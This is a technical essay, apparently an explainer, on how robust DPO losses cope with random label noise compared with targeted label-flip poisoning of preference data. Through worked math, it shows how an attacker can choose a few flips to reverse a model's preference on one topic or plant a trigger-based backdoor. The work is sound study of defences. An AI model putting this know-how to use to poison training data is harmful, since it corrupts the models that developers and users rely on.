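# Random label noise and targeted poisoning of preference data: what robust losses protect against

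## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and the effect of one flipped label

Preference tuning is a late stage of language model training that changes which answers the model tends to give. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers. The data for preference tuning come from an annotator (a person, or sometimes another model) who reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up a preference pair.

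Some of the labels will be wrong because annotators misjudge and many comparisons are close. Someone who can edit the dataset may also swap labels on purpose to push the model towards answers they want. Several training losses tolerate wrong labels, but most assume that the errors are random. They may or may not resist someone who chooses which pairs to mislabel, and the effect of a single swapped label on training explains why that case needs separate analysis.

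### From a comparison to a loss

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the standard way of collecting pairs, which is to sample two responses to each prompt from the model after imitation training and ask people which one they prefer. They add that in practice one would rather reuse a public dataset than gather new labels. Reusing a dataset saves a lot of money, but it also means that the people who train a model often took no part in the labelling.

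To learn from comparisons, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has the same form as the formula behind chess ratings. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

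$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, annotators pick each one half the time. With a reward gap of 2, they pick the better response about 88% of the time, so about 12% of honest labels favor the worse response. A label that contradicts the reward is therefore not by itself a sign of tampering. A flip, by contrast, swaps the preferred and rejected responses of an existing pair, whichever one the annotator chose.

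The older way to use such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from a frozen starting copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here KL is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, and the constant $\beta > 0$ sets the price of drifting. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the fact that this problem has an exact solution. The best model for a given reward is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down by its reward:

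$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a formula for the annotators' choices written entirely in the language model's own probabilities, and one can fit it directly by maximum likelihood. The loss on one pair is

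$$\ell = -\log \sigma(z), \qquad z = \beta\,\big(\Lambda_\theta - \Lambda_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the response labelled as preferred, $y_l$ is the rejected one and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The log-ratio $\Lambda = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}$ measures how much more probable a model $\pi$ makes the first response than the second. Its value is $\Lambda_\theta$ for the model in training and $\Lambda_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) puts the method's appeal down to what it leaves out: with no reward model and no reinforcement learning, it is simpler to implement and more stable to train.

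The margin $z$ measures how strongly the model favours the response labelled as preferred, relative to the reference model. When training starts from the reference model, every margin is initially zero. A positive margin means the model has moved towards the label, and a negative margin means it has moved against it. Because the margin is relative, it can be positive even when the model still gives the rejected response a higher probability, as long as the gap has narrowed since the start.

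### The weight of each pair

Training lowers the loss by stepping against its gradient, so the gradient shows how much influence each pair has. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ with respect to $z$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla \ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The bracketed term gives the direction of the update, which raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-z)$ gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. At the start of training, $z = 0$ and every pair has weight 0.5. When the model agrees with a label at $z = 4$, the weight is only 0.018, so the pair has little effect. When the model disagrees at $z = -4$, the weight is 0.982.

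DPO puts the most weight on pairs whose labels the model contradicts. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting important because a naive version without it could make the language model degenerate. When the labels are sound, the weighting is also sensible, because it concentrates training on the pairs the model still gets wrong. But if the model has already learned which of two responses is better, and someone has swapped the label on another pair of the same kind, that pair's margin is strongly negative and standard DPO gives it nearly full weight. The damage is limited because the weight cannot exceed 1, whereas under a squared loss it would keep growing as the disagreement grew.

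### What one flip does to the gradient

The effect of a flip is easiest to see in a simplified model, the log-linear policy. Each prompt and response has a fixed list of numerical features $\psi(x,y)$, and the model's only parameters are the weights $\theta$ on those features:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\psi(x,y)^\top\theta)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\psi(x,y')^\top\theta)}.$$

This simplification is closer to real systems than it looks, because it amounts to freezing all of a language model except its last layer. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) point out in *Provably Robust DPO* that removing that layer gives such features, and $\theta$ is then the layer's weights.

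Write $v = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$ for the feature difference of a pair. The denominators cancel in the margin, which becomes a linear function of the parameters,

$$z = \beta\,(v^\top\theta - b),$$

where $b = \Lambda_{\text{ref}}$, the reference model's log-ratio, does not depend on $\theta$. The gradient simplifies to $-\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,v$.

Now flip the pair. The two responses trade places, so $v$ becomes $-v$ and $z$ becomes $-z$, and the gradient becomes $+\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v$. Subtracting the old gradient from the new one gives

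$$\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v + \beta\,\sigma(-z)\,v = \beta v,$$

because $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$ for every $z$. The parameters have dropped out. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved this identity and built their attacks on it: flipping a pair shifts its DPO gradient by the fixed vector $\beta v$, at the first step of training and at the last.

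The same result follows from the loss itself. Since $-\log\sigma(-z) = -\log\sigma(z) + z$, flipping the label adds exactly $z$ to the pair's loss. Because $z$ is linear in $\theta$, the added term has the same gradient everywhere and does not change the curvature of the loss.

A small example makes this concrete. Let $\beta = 1$, $b = 0$ and $v = (0.6, -0.8)$, and let the current parameters be $\theta = (2, -1)$. Then $z = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, so the model agrees with the label. The loss is 0.127, the weight is 0.119, and the gradient is $-0.119\,v$, or about $(-0.07, 0.10)$. After the flip the margin is $-2$, the loss is 2.127, the weight is 0.881, and the gradient is $+0.881\,v$, or about $(0.53, -0.70)$. The difference is $(0.6, -0.8)$, which is $v$. The same arithmetic at other margins:

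| Margin before the flip | Loss before | Weight before | Loss after | Weight after | Sum of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 1 |
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 1 |

At a margin of 2, the flipped pair has 7.4 times the weight of the intact pair, and its gradient points the opposite way. Balancing it would take more than seven intact pairs with the same features and margin. The total shift is the same in every row, but the proportions due to losing the correct label and gaining the wrong one vary.

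Since the shift is fixed, anyone who knows the features can compute it for every pair before training begins. Flipping a set of pairs shifts the total gradient by the sum of their vectors $\beta v$, so an attacker can choose pairs whose vectors add up to the shift they want. For defense, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) ranks pairs by the length of $\beta v$, which is the same whether or not someone has already flipped the pair.

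This length varies widely between pairs. If feature vectors have length at most 1, as the theory assumes, a single flip can shift the gradient by at most $2\beta$, and it reaches that maximum only when the two responses have opposite features. When $v$ is zero, the flip has no effect. In an experiment on 160,000 training pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with features from a small frozen text encoder, Yang and colleagues found 35,256 pairs with zero impact, more than a fifth of the total. The number of flipped labels is therefore a poor guide to the damage, which also depends on the directions of the vectors.

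### Neural networks

When training changes the whole network, part of the result survives. A flip still turns $z$ into $-z$ and still adds $z$ to the loss, so the shift in the gradient is still exactly the gradient of $z$:

$$\beta\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

This vector is no longer constant, because it now depends on the current parameters. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) shows this dependence for single tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. It derives the DPO gradient with respect to each token's raw score, which the network then turns into a probability. For a token that appears in the preferred response, that gradient contains the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model currently gives the token. A flip therefore shifts the gradient on that score by $\beta(1-p)$. At $p = 0.1$ the shift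 is $0.9\beta$, but if training later raises $p$ to 0.9, the same flip produces a shift of $0.1\beta$.

Yang and colleagues list the difficulties this creates in their paper on attacks. Computing the vectors takes a separate backward pass through the network for each pair, whereas the log-linear case needs only a subtraction of features. A set of flips that cancels the gradient at the attacker's target makes that target a stationary point of the loss. But a neural network's loss is not convex, so training may settle somewhere else, and a small leftover gradient no longer guarantees a model close to the target. These difficulties hinder proofs and exact planning, but an attacker can succeed without a guarantee, so they give no reason to think that neural networks are safer.

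The identity also holds for RLHF, with a similar limitation. Flipping a pair shifts the gradient of the reward model's loss by the difference between the reward gradients of the two responses. If the reward is linear in its features, that difference is again a fixed vector. But the language model is then trained with reinforcement learning, and the effect of a distorted reward on the final model depends on how that training runs.

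### Accidents and opponents

The constant shift alone shows why it matters who chooses the flips. In a made-up dataset of 100 pairs, ninety concern programming and have $v = (1, 0)$, and ten concern one medical question and have $v = (0, 1)$. At the start of training, every margin is zero and every weight is one half. With clean labels, the first update moves the parameters in the direction $(45\beta, 5\beta)$, which is strongly towards the preferred programming answers and less strongly towards the preferred medical ones.

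Suppose ten labels are wrong by accident. On average, nine are in programming and one is in medicine, and the update becomes $(36\beta, 4\beta)$. It points in the same direction but is a fifth shorter, so the model learns the same preferences more slowly.

If an opponent instead makes all ten flips among the medical pairs, the update becomes $(45\beta, -5\beta)$. The programming component is unchanged, but on the medical question the model moves towards the answers that annotators rejected. The update changes by about as much as it did with the accidental errors ($10\beta$ against roughly $9\beta$), and 10% of all labels are wrong in both cases. Multiplying the update by 1.25 would correct the accidental damage on average, but with the opponent's dataset it would push the model further in the wrong direction on the medical question.

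The example is artificial, since real features overlap and margins do not stay at zero, but the difference it shows between random and targeted flips matters for any loss described as robust. A loss can be tested by flipping labels at random and checking that the model comes out much the same, but passing that test does not show how the loss would perform against an opponent who knows which labels to flip.

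## Random flips, chosen flips and backdoors

Papers on preference tuning use "noise", "corruption" and "poisoning" for several different processes, and a proof about one may not apply to another. The processes differ in who, if anyone, picks the affected pairs, how much that person knows, and how much they can change a pair.

### Errors that nobody aims

Under random flips, each pair's label flips with the same probability $\varepsilon$, independently of every other pair. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced this model for yes-or-no labels and called it classification noise. In its example, a trainee customs official learns to spot smugglers by searching every traveller, but some searches miss contraband and some innocent travellers are carrying somebody else's. The travellers are still a fair sample of the people who pass through, and only the labels are sometimes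 wrong, as with flips in preference data. The flip rate has to stay below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information about the true preferences, and above it they are evidence for the opposite preferences.

Real annotators do not err at one fixed rate. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip probability depend on the pair. In their model an annotator first chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and then some outside factor, such as a distraction, flips the choice with probability $\varepsilon(\tilde x)$, where $\tilde x$ stands for the prompt and its two responses. If $p$ is the Bradley–Terry probability of the label in the dataset, the chance of seeing that label becomes

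$$(1-\varepsilon(\tilde x))\,p + \varepsilon(\tilde x)\,(1-p).$$

They expect more flips where the responses are long or hard to read, and their correction, FA-DPO, relies on an estimate of $\varepsilon(\tilde x)$.

Neither model includes an adversary, so neither specifies what an attacker knows or wants. Xu and colleagues list malicious alteration among the causes of flips, and the formula allows $\varepsilon(\tilde x)$ to be 1 on a single topic and 0 everywhere else. But a method that uses only the labels would then have to detect that every label on that topic was wrong, even though annotators who honestly preferred the other answers would have produced exactly the same data.

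### Corruption with an author

Statisticians often describe hostile data with Huber's contamination model, in which each data point comes from the true distribution $P$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from another distribution $Q$ with probability $\varepsilon$. The adversary, who may know $P$ and the training method, picks $Q$ to make the estimate as wrong as possible. $Q$ can be any distribution, including one made of invented prompts and responses, but the adversary must choose it before the sample is drawn and cannot remove genuine points. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also defines a stronger version that allows removal. In this version, the adversary replaces $P$ with any distribution within total variation distance $\eta$ of it, which means deleting up to a share $\eta$ of the probability and putting the same amount elsewhere.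 A label flip is a special case, because it deletes a pair with one label and adds the same pair with the other.

An adversary who makes chosen flips sees all $N$ pairs in a finished dataset and swaps the labels in any set $A$ of at most $K$ pairs, but cannot write new prompts or responses. In their work on attacks, Yang and colleagues assume the adversary seeks the fewest flips that make DPO produce a model within a set distance of a target policy. In their theory, the adversary knows the features of every pair, the reference model and the loss. Their later work on defence assumes no particular aim and allows any set $A$ of at most $K$ pairs. The defender has the possibly altered dataset and an upper bound on $K$, but no clean labels to check against.

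Injection adds new pairs and leaves the existing ones unchanged. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who knows the clean dataset, the reference model and the learning method, and who wants to bring the trained model close to a target policy by adding as few pairs as possible. Given a prompt, one response and any vector, this attacker can write a second response so that the feature difference between the two is that vector. An attacker limited to flips must work with the feature differences already in the data, but flipping leaves the size of the dataset unchanged, and every prompt and response in it is genuine.

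An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to behave normally on ordinary prompts and misbehave when a trigger is present. Some of the earlier attacks that Nika and colleagues review insert trigger words into training prompts, which requires the ability to write prompts. An attacker who can only flip labels has to find a trigger that already occurs in the data, such as a product name, a language or a formatting habit, and then flip only the pairs that contain it. The other pairs keep the model's behaviour normal on the prompts that a tester who doesn't know the trigger is likely to try.

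### Average and worst-case guarantees

For random flips, a typical theorem bounds the damage on average over the flips, or with high probability:

$$\Pr_{\text{flips}}\big[\text{damage} \le B\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

For chosen flips, the bound has to hold for every set the adversary might pick:

$$\max_{A\,:\,|A|\le K}\ \text{damage}(A) \le B.$$

The first statement can be true even if some rare patterns of flips do severe harm, as long as their total probability is below $\delta$. A single harmful set of flips makes the second statement false, however unlikely that set would be by chance. Yang and colleagues state their goal in the second form and measure damage as the distance between the trained model and the clean policy.

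The proof that Angluin and Laird give shows why random flips are comparatively mild. Suppose a candidate rule is wrong on a share $d$ of cases. It disagrees with a noisy label either when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong, so its total rate of disagreement is

$$d(1-\varepsilon) + (1-d)\,\varepsilon = \varepsilon + d(1-2\varepsilon).$$

The true rule has $d = 0$ and disagrees with the labels at rate $\varepsilon$. Every other rule disagrees more often, by an amount proportional to its own error. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a rule that is wrong on 10% of cases disagrees with 34% of the labels, against 30% for the true rule. Noise narrows the gap from 10 points to 4, but the ranking of the rules stays the same, and with enough examples the learner can tell them apart. The number of examples needed grows roughly as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$,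 so 30% noise requires about six times as much data as clean labels.

The argument fails when someone chooses the errors, because it relies on noise adding the same amount to every rule's disagreement. Leslie Valiant had already proposed a harsher model in 1985. For each example, a biased coin decides whether an adversary may replace it with anything at all. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, give this adversary unlimited computing power and knowledge of the true rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state. They prove that no learner can reach an error below $\tau$ on every distribution unless the malicious error rate is below $\tau/(1+\tau)$. For 90% accuracy the limit is about 9%, whereas some families of rules remain learnable from random flips at any fixed rate below 50%.

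Their proof bears directly on preference data. It considers two rules that agree on all the common cases but disagree on two rare ones, $u$ and $w$. Under the first rule, $u$ is positive and $w$ is negative, and the second rule reverses these labels. Suppose the first rule is true and $u$ makes up 10% of the genuine positive examples. With an error rate of 1/11, genuine examples of $u$ arrive with probability $\frac{10}{11}\times 0.1 = \frac{1}{11}$. The adversary uses every error to present $w$ as positive, which also happens with probability $\frac{1}{11}$. If the second rule were true, the adversary could produce identical data by swapping the roles of $u$ and $w$. The learner therefore has to guess which rule is true, however many examples it sees. The adversary succeeds by concentrating all its errors on a small region where few genuine examples contradict them.

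Chosen flips resemble a still stronger model called nasty noise, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in 2002. In this model, the adversary sees the complete sample before picking which examples to corrupt. Blanc and colleagues studied how much this choice adds when the learner has limited computing time. It adds almost nothing if the learner must cope with every distribution. But if the examples come from one fixed distribution, then under a standard cryptographic assumption, the tolerable rate of nasty noise can be smaller than that of malicious noise by an arbitrarily large factor. The problem that separates the two is artificial, and it works because an adversary who can only add examples leaves the genuine ones in place, where a contradiction may show that something is wrong. Overwriting a genuine example leaves no such contradiction, and neither does flipping a preference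 pair.

Blanc and colleagues note that, with unlimited computing time, a learner can keep its error to a small multiple of the corruption rate in both models. This limits only the overall error. A trained model that gives wrong answers on only one topic still has a low overall error if few prompts concern that topic.

### One hundred pairs among ten thousand

Take a dataset of 10,000 preference pairs, of which 100 compare the same two kinds of answer to one medical question. The clean labels all favour the correct answer. Assume for now that the model has a separate parameter for this topic, so that no other pair affects it. If $k$ of the 100 labels flip, the local flip share is $q = k/100$, the fraction of flipped labels among the pairs that bear on the topic. Let $z$ be the margin in favour of the correct answer. The DPO loss on the topic is then

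$$-100\,\big[(1-q)\log\sigma(z) + q\log\sigma(-z)\big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(z) = 1-q$, or $z = \log\frac{1-q}{q}$. Training moves the model towards the correct answer when $q$ is below one half and away from it when $q$ is above.

Random flips at 30% corrupt about 3,000 labels in the whole dataset. On the topic they flip 30 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.6, and reversing the majority takes 51. The probability of that is

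$$\sum_{k=51}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{100-k} \approx 9\times10^{-6},$$

or about 1 in 110,000. (Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that avoids the sum, gives $e^{-2\cdot 21^2/100} \approx 1.5\times10^{-4}$.) Even if the dataset consisted of 100 topics of this size, the chance that random flips would reverse any of them would be below 1 in 1,000.

An adversary can reverse the preference on the topic with 51 flips (0.51% of the data). If 51 flips were spread at random over the dataset, about 0.5 of them would land on the topic on average, and the chance of all 51 landing there is around $10^{-109}$. An average over all sets of 51 flips therefore gives almost no weight to the set an adversary would pick.

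Flipping 51 labels makes the margin only just negative, at $z = -0.04$. If the reference model strongly favoured the correct answer, a slightly negative margin weakens that preference without overturning it. Flipping 70 labels, still only 0.7% of the data, moves the margin to $-0.85$, which is as large as the positive margin that typically remains after 30% random flips. The attacker needs fewer flips when honest annotators disagree. If the clean labels had split 88 to 12, 39 flips would have been enough to make the margin negative.

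The size of the topic affects accidents and attacks very differently.

| Pairs on the topic | Flips that reverse the majority | Share of 10,000 pairs | Chance that random flips at 30% do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.03% | 16% |
| 25 | 13 | 0.13% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 51 | 0.51% | 0.0009% |
| 1,000 | 501 | 5.01% | below $10^{-35}$ |

Collecting more pairs on a topic lowers the risk from random flips exponentially, but the number of pairs an attacker must flip grows only in proportion. On topics with very few pairs, random flips are a danger too. An attacker who adds pairs instead of flipping existing ones would need 101 to outvote 100, about twice the 51 flips that would otherwise be enough. Blanc and colleagues find the same factor of two for learners that ignore contradictory examples, where an adversary who can only add examples needs two to achieve what overwriting one would.

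After 51 flips, the topic has 49 labels for one answer and 51 for the other. A defender who allows for up to 51 flips cannot tell whether all the labels originally favoured the first answer and the adversary flipped 51, or all of them favoured the second and the adversary flipped 49. No defence could settle this from the labels alone. This is a small example of the argument in Kearns and Li's proof.

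Liu, Kong and Oh (2021), in *Differential privacy and robust statistics in high dimensions*, describe the trimmed mean, which discards a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values before averaging. To apply it here, we can score each pair $+1$ if its label supports the correct medical answer, $-1$ if it opposes it and 0 if it concerns something else. The clean average is 0.01. Trimming 1% from each end removes all 100 informative values, so the trimmed average is 0 both before and after the 51 flips. The attack fails, but the model also learns nothing about the topic from clean data. Avoiding this trade-off requires information from elsewhere, such as a few trusted labels or related topics.

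A real model has no separate parameter for each topic, and what it learns from one set of pairs carries over to others. A model with two parameters shows the effect. Suppose $\theta_1$ applies to every pair and represents a general lesson, such as that accurate answers beat inaccurate ones, while $\theta_2$ applies only to pairs on the topic. The margin for the correct answer is then $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ on the topic and $\theta_1$ elsewhere. At the first step of training every pair has weight one half, so with $k$ flips on the topic the update is proportional to $10{,}000 - 2k$ for $\theta_1$ and to $100 - 2k$ for $\theta_2$. Even with all 100 labels flipped, the change in the topic's margin is proportional to $9{,}800 - 100$, so the model moves towards the correct answer on the topic. With longer training $\theta_2$ can offset this effect, because the 9,900 other pairs soon have large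 margins and little weight. If training converges with no penalty on $\theta_2$, the topic's margin again depends on $q$ alone, and 51 flips are enough to reverse the preference. Stopping early or penalising large parameters raises that number.

A backdoor works the same way, with the trigger in place of the topic. The attacker needs $\theta_2$ to outweigh a general lesson that the rest of the data keeps reinforcing. Sharing can also help the attacker. If the general lesson is misleading on the topic (say, that longer answers are better, where the correct answer is short), it already pushes the model towards the wrong answer, and the attacker can also flip labels on pairs outside the topic that have overlapping features. The figure of 51 is therefore specific to the simplified model, and only attacks on trained models can show how many flips are needed in practice.

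A random flip rate of 30% means that $q$ is close to 30% on every topic of reasonable size. With a chosen flip rate of 0.51%, $q$ can be anywhere from 0 to 51% on a topic of 100 pairs, and up to 100% on a topic of 51 pairs or fewer. The two rates are therefore not directly comparable, and a rate almost sixty times smaller does not make the chosen flips a milder corruption.

### Cases that are hard to place

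Suppose a fifth of the annotators consistently prefer flattering answers. By the definition of a flip, none of their labels has flipped, since each records what the annotator chose. But if we treat the majority's preference as the truth, these labels are pair-dependent flips, with a probability $q$ of 20% where flattery and quality conflict and zero elsewhere. If the project assigns pairs to annotators at random, $q$ stays near 20% on the conflicting pairs, and the majority's preference still prevails. If this group happens to label all the pairs in one language, $q$ on the conflicting pairs in that language can approach 100%, which does as much damage as a well-aimed attack even though nobody intended one.

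A careless annotator who tosses a coin for every label gets about half of them wrong. If their work is spread evenly over the dataset, it only raises $\varepsilon$ slightly. But if they label exactly the 100 medical pairs, about 50 of those labels are wrong, or 0.5% of the dataset, and there is a 46% chance that most of the medical labels are wrong. The errors are independent and nobody chose which labels to flip, but the flip probability is one half on this topic and zero elsewhere, so a guarantee for a uniform 0.5% rate does not apply. An audit that reports only the overall error rate would miss this concentration of errors.

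The way a company collects ratings can determine which definition of attack fits a coordinated group of users. If users rate answers to their own prompts, the group can submit as many prompts on its chosen topic as it likes. This is injection, but with less power than Nika and colleagues assume, because the model writes the responses. If the company instead assigns existing pairs to raters at random, chance decides which pairs the group labels. This is close to malicious noise, except that the group controls only the labels. A group that makes up 5% of the raters would receive about five of the 100 medical pairs, and the probability of receiving the 51 it needs is below $10^{-38}$. Random assignment gives this protection without any change to the training loss, but it does not help against someone who can edit the finished dataset. It also doesn't show whether the group is attacking at all.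 People who sincerely hold an unusual view and people who are paid to feign it can submit the same labels, and a loss computed from those labels is then the same for both.

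## Losses that cancel random flips on average

If every label flips with the same known probability, the flips change the training loss by a predictable amount on average, so one can subtract that amount in advance. Natarajan and others derived this correction for yes-or-no classification in 2013. Ray Chowdhury, Natarajan and others later adapted it to preference pairs and called the result robust DPO (rDPO).

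### The correction in rDPO

Write $\ell(z)$ for the DPO loss at margin $z$, which a flip turns into $\ell(-z)$. For an assumed flip rate $\varepsilon$ below one half, rDPO replaces $\ell$ with

$$\hat\ell(z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The numerator subtracts a share of the loss that the pair would have had with the opposite label. Suppose the clean label gives margin $z$. The dataset contains that label with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the opposite one with probability $\varepsilon$, so the expected loss is

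$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\hat\ell(-z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(z) = \ell(z).$$

The terms in $\ell(-z)$ cancel, and $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2$ equals $1-2\varepsilon$. The rDPO loss on noisy labels, averaged over the possible flips, therefore equals the DPO loss on clean labels for any model parameters.

Since a flip adds $z$ to the DPO loss, the formula simplifies to

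$$\hat\ell(z) = \ell(z) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,z.$$

rDPO is DPO with a constant bonus for each unit of agreement with the label. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ the bonus is 0.75, which raises a pair's weight in the gradient from $\sigma(-z)$ to $\sigma(-z) + 0.75$. The weight therefore stays above 0.75 even as the model learns the pair, whereas under DPO it would fade toward zero.

The proof requires $\varepsilon$ to equal the true flip rate. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume the trainer knows this rate, and suggest tuning $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation in practice. On Anthropic's dialogue data, where the true rate is unknown, they tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best results with 0.1.

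The role of independence is harder to see in the proof, because expected values add up whether or not the flips are independent. If a single biased coin toss reversed every label in the dataset with probability 0.3, each label would still flip with probability 0.3, and the expected rDPO loss would still be exactly right. But any actual dataset would be either entirely correct or entirely wrong, and the average would describe neither case. Independent flips largely even out in a big dataset, so the loss on one such dataset comes close to its expected value.

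The flip rate must also be the same for every pair. If half the pairs flip at 10% and the other half at 50%, the overall rate is 30%, but a correction for 30% overcorrects the first half, and the labels in the second half contain no information about the true preferences.

Given these premises, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues bound the distance between the trained parameters $\hat\theta$ and the optimal ones $\theta^*$. For a log-linear policy with $d$ parameters, $n$ pairs and features that vary in every direction, with high probability

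$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\hat\Sigma} = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma\beta(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\right).$$

Here $\gamma$ is a lower bound on the slope of the sigmoid over the margins the model can reach, and $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the feature differences. To reach the same accuracy, rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels, or 25 times as many at a flip rate of 40%. For neural networks, the bound has another term that does not shrink as the dataset grows.

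Even where the bound applies, it only loosely limits errors on small topics, because the norm counts an error in proportion to how much the data vary in that direction. If a feature equals 1 on 1% of the pairs and 0 on the rest, an error of size $e$ in its parameter adds only $0.1e$ to the distance.

rDPO does well when its assumptions hold. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues built 10,000 preference pairs from film reviews, flipped labels at random with probability 0.4, and trained GPT-2 Large to write positive reviews. After 1,000 steps, a sentiment classifier gave the rDPO model's reviews a mean score of 0.99, the same as for DPO trained on clean labels. Reviews from the model trained with DPO on the noisy labels scored 0.88.

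### When the flips fall on one topic

An adversary does not have to flip labels independently or at the same rate everywhere. The effect on rDPO follows from its formula in a few lines, although this derivation is not part of the paper by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues. Take a topic with its own parameter and a local flip share $q$, and let $z$ be the margin in favour of the correct answer. The average rDPO loss per pair on the topic is

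$$(1-q)\,\hat\ell(z) + q\,\hat\ell(-z) = (1-s)\,\ell(z) + s\,\ell(-z), \qquad s = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The right-hand side is the loss that standard DPO would have if a share $s$ of the topic's labels had flipped. Subtracting one half from $s$ gives

$$s - \tfrac12 = \frac{q-\tfrac12}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

rDPO stretches the distance between the flip share $q$ and one half by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 2.5 at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. A topic with $q = 0.3$ then gets an effective share of $s = 0$, as if its labels were clean, which is the purpose of the correction. With $q = 0.6$, the loss is the same as DPO's with three quarters of the labels flipped. With $q = 1$, the effective share is 1.75, which no real dataset could have.

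When the share $s$ is at least 1, the loss keeps falling as the margin becomes more negative, so training pushes the model towards the attacker's answer for as long as it runs. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, this happens once 70% of the topic's labels have flipped. Standard DPO would settle at a margin of $-0.85$ on the same labels.

When fewer than half of the labels are flipped, the stretching helps the defender. With $q = 0.4$, rDPO settles at a margin of 1.10 in favour of the correct answer, while DPO settles at 0.41. But the correction only makes the model more confident in whichever answer has the majority of labels. The threshold stays at one half for every value of $\varepsilon$, so on an isolated topic the attacker needs 51 flips out of 100 with either loss.

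The gradient shows the same thing for a single pair. In the log-linear model, an intact pair has the rDPO gradient $-\beta\,[\sigma(-z) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)]\,v$, and flipping it changes the gradient to $+\beta\,[\sigma(z) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)]\,v$. The difference is

$$\beta v\left[\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) + \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\right] = \frac{\beta v}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

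The shift under rDPO, like the one under DPO, does not depend on the parameters, but at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ it is 2.5 times as large. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that on flipped pairs rDPO is "more aggressive in the wrong direction" than DPO. They answer that fewer than half the labels flip, so the updates go in the right direction on average. This holds for the dataset as a whole, and if the flips are random it also holds for every topic. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can make it false on one topic.

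Intact pairs also gain weight. At the first step every margin is zero, so every weight rises from 0.5 to 1.25. The update therefore has the same direction as under DPO, and a lower learning rate would undo the change. The two losses diverge later, when DPO has nearly stopped training on pairs the model has learned but rDPO is still training on them.

Label smoothing changes the gradient in the opposite direction. This older technique, which Mitchell applied to DPO in 2023, treats each label as slightly uncertain and uses the loss

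$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = \ell(z) + \varepsilon z.$$

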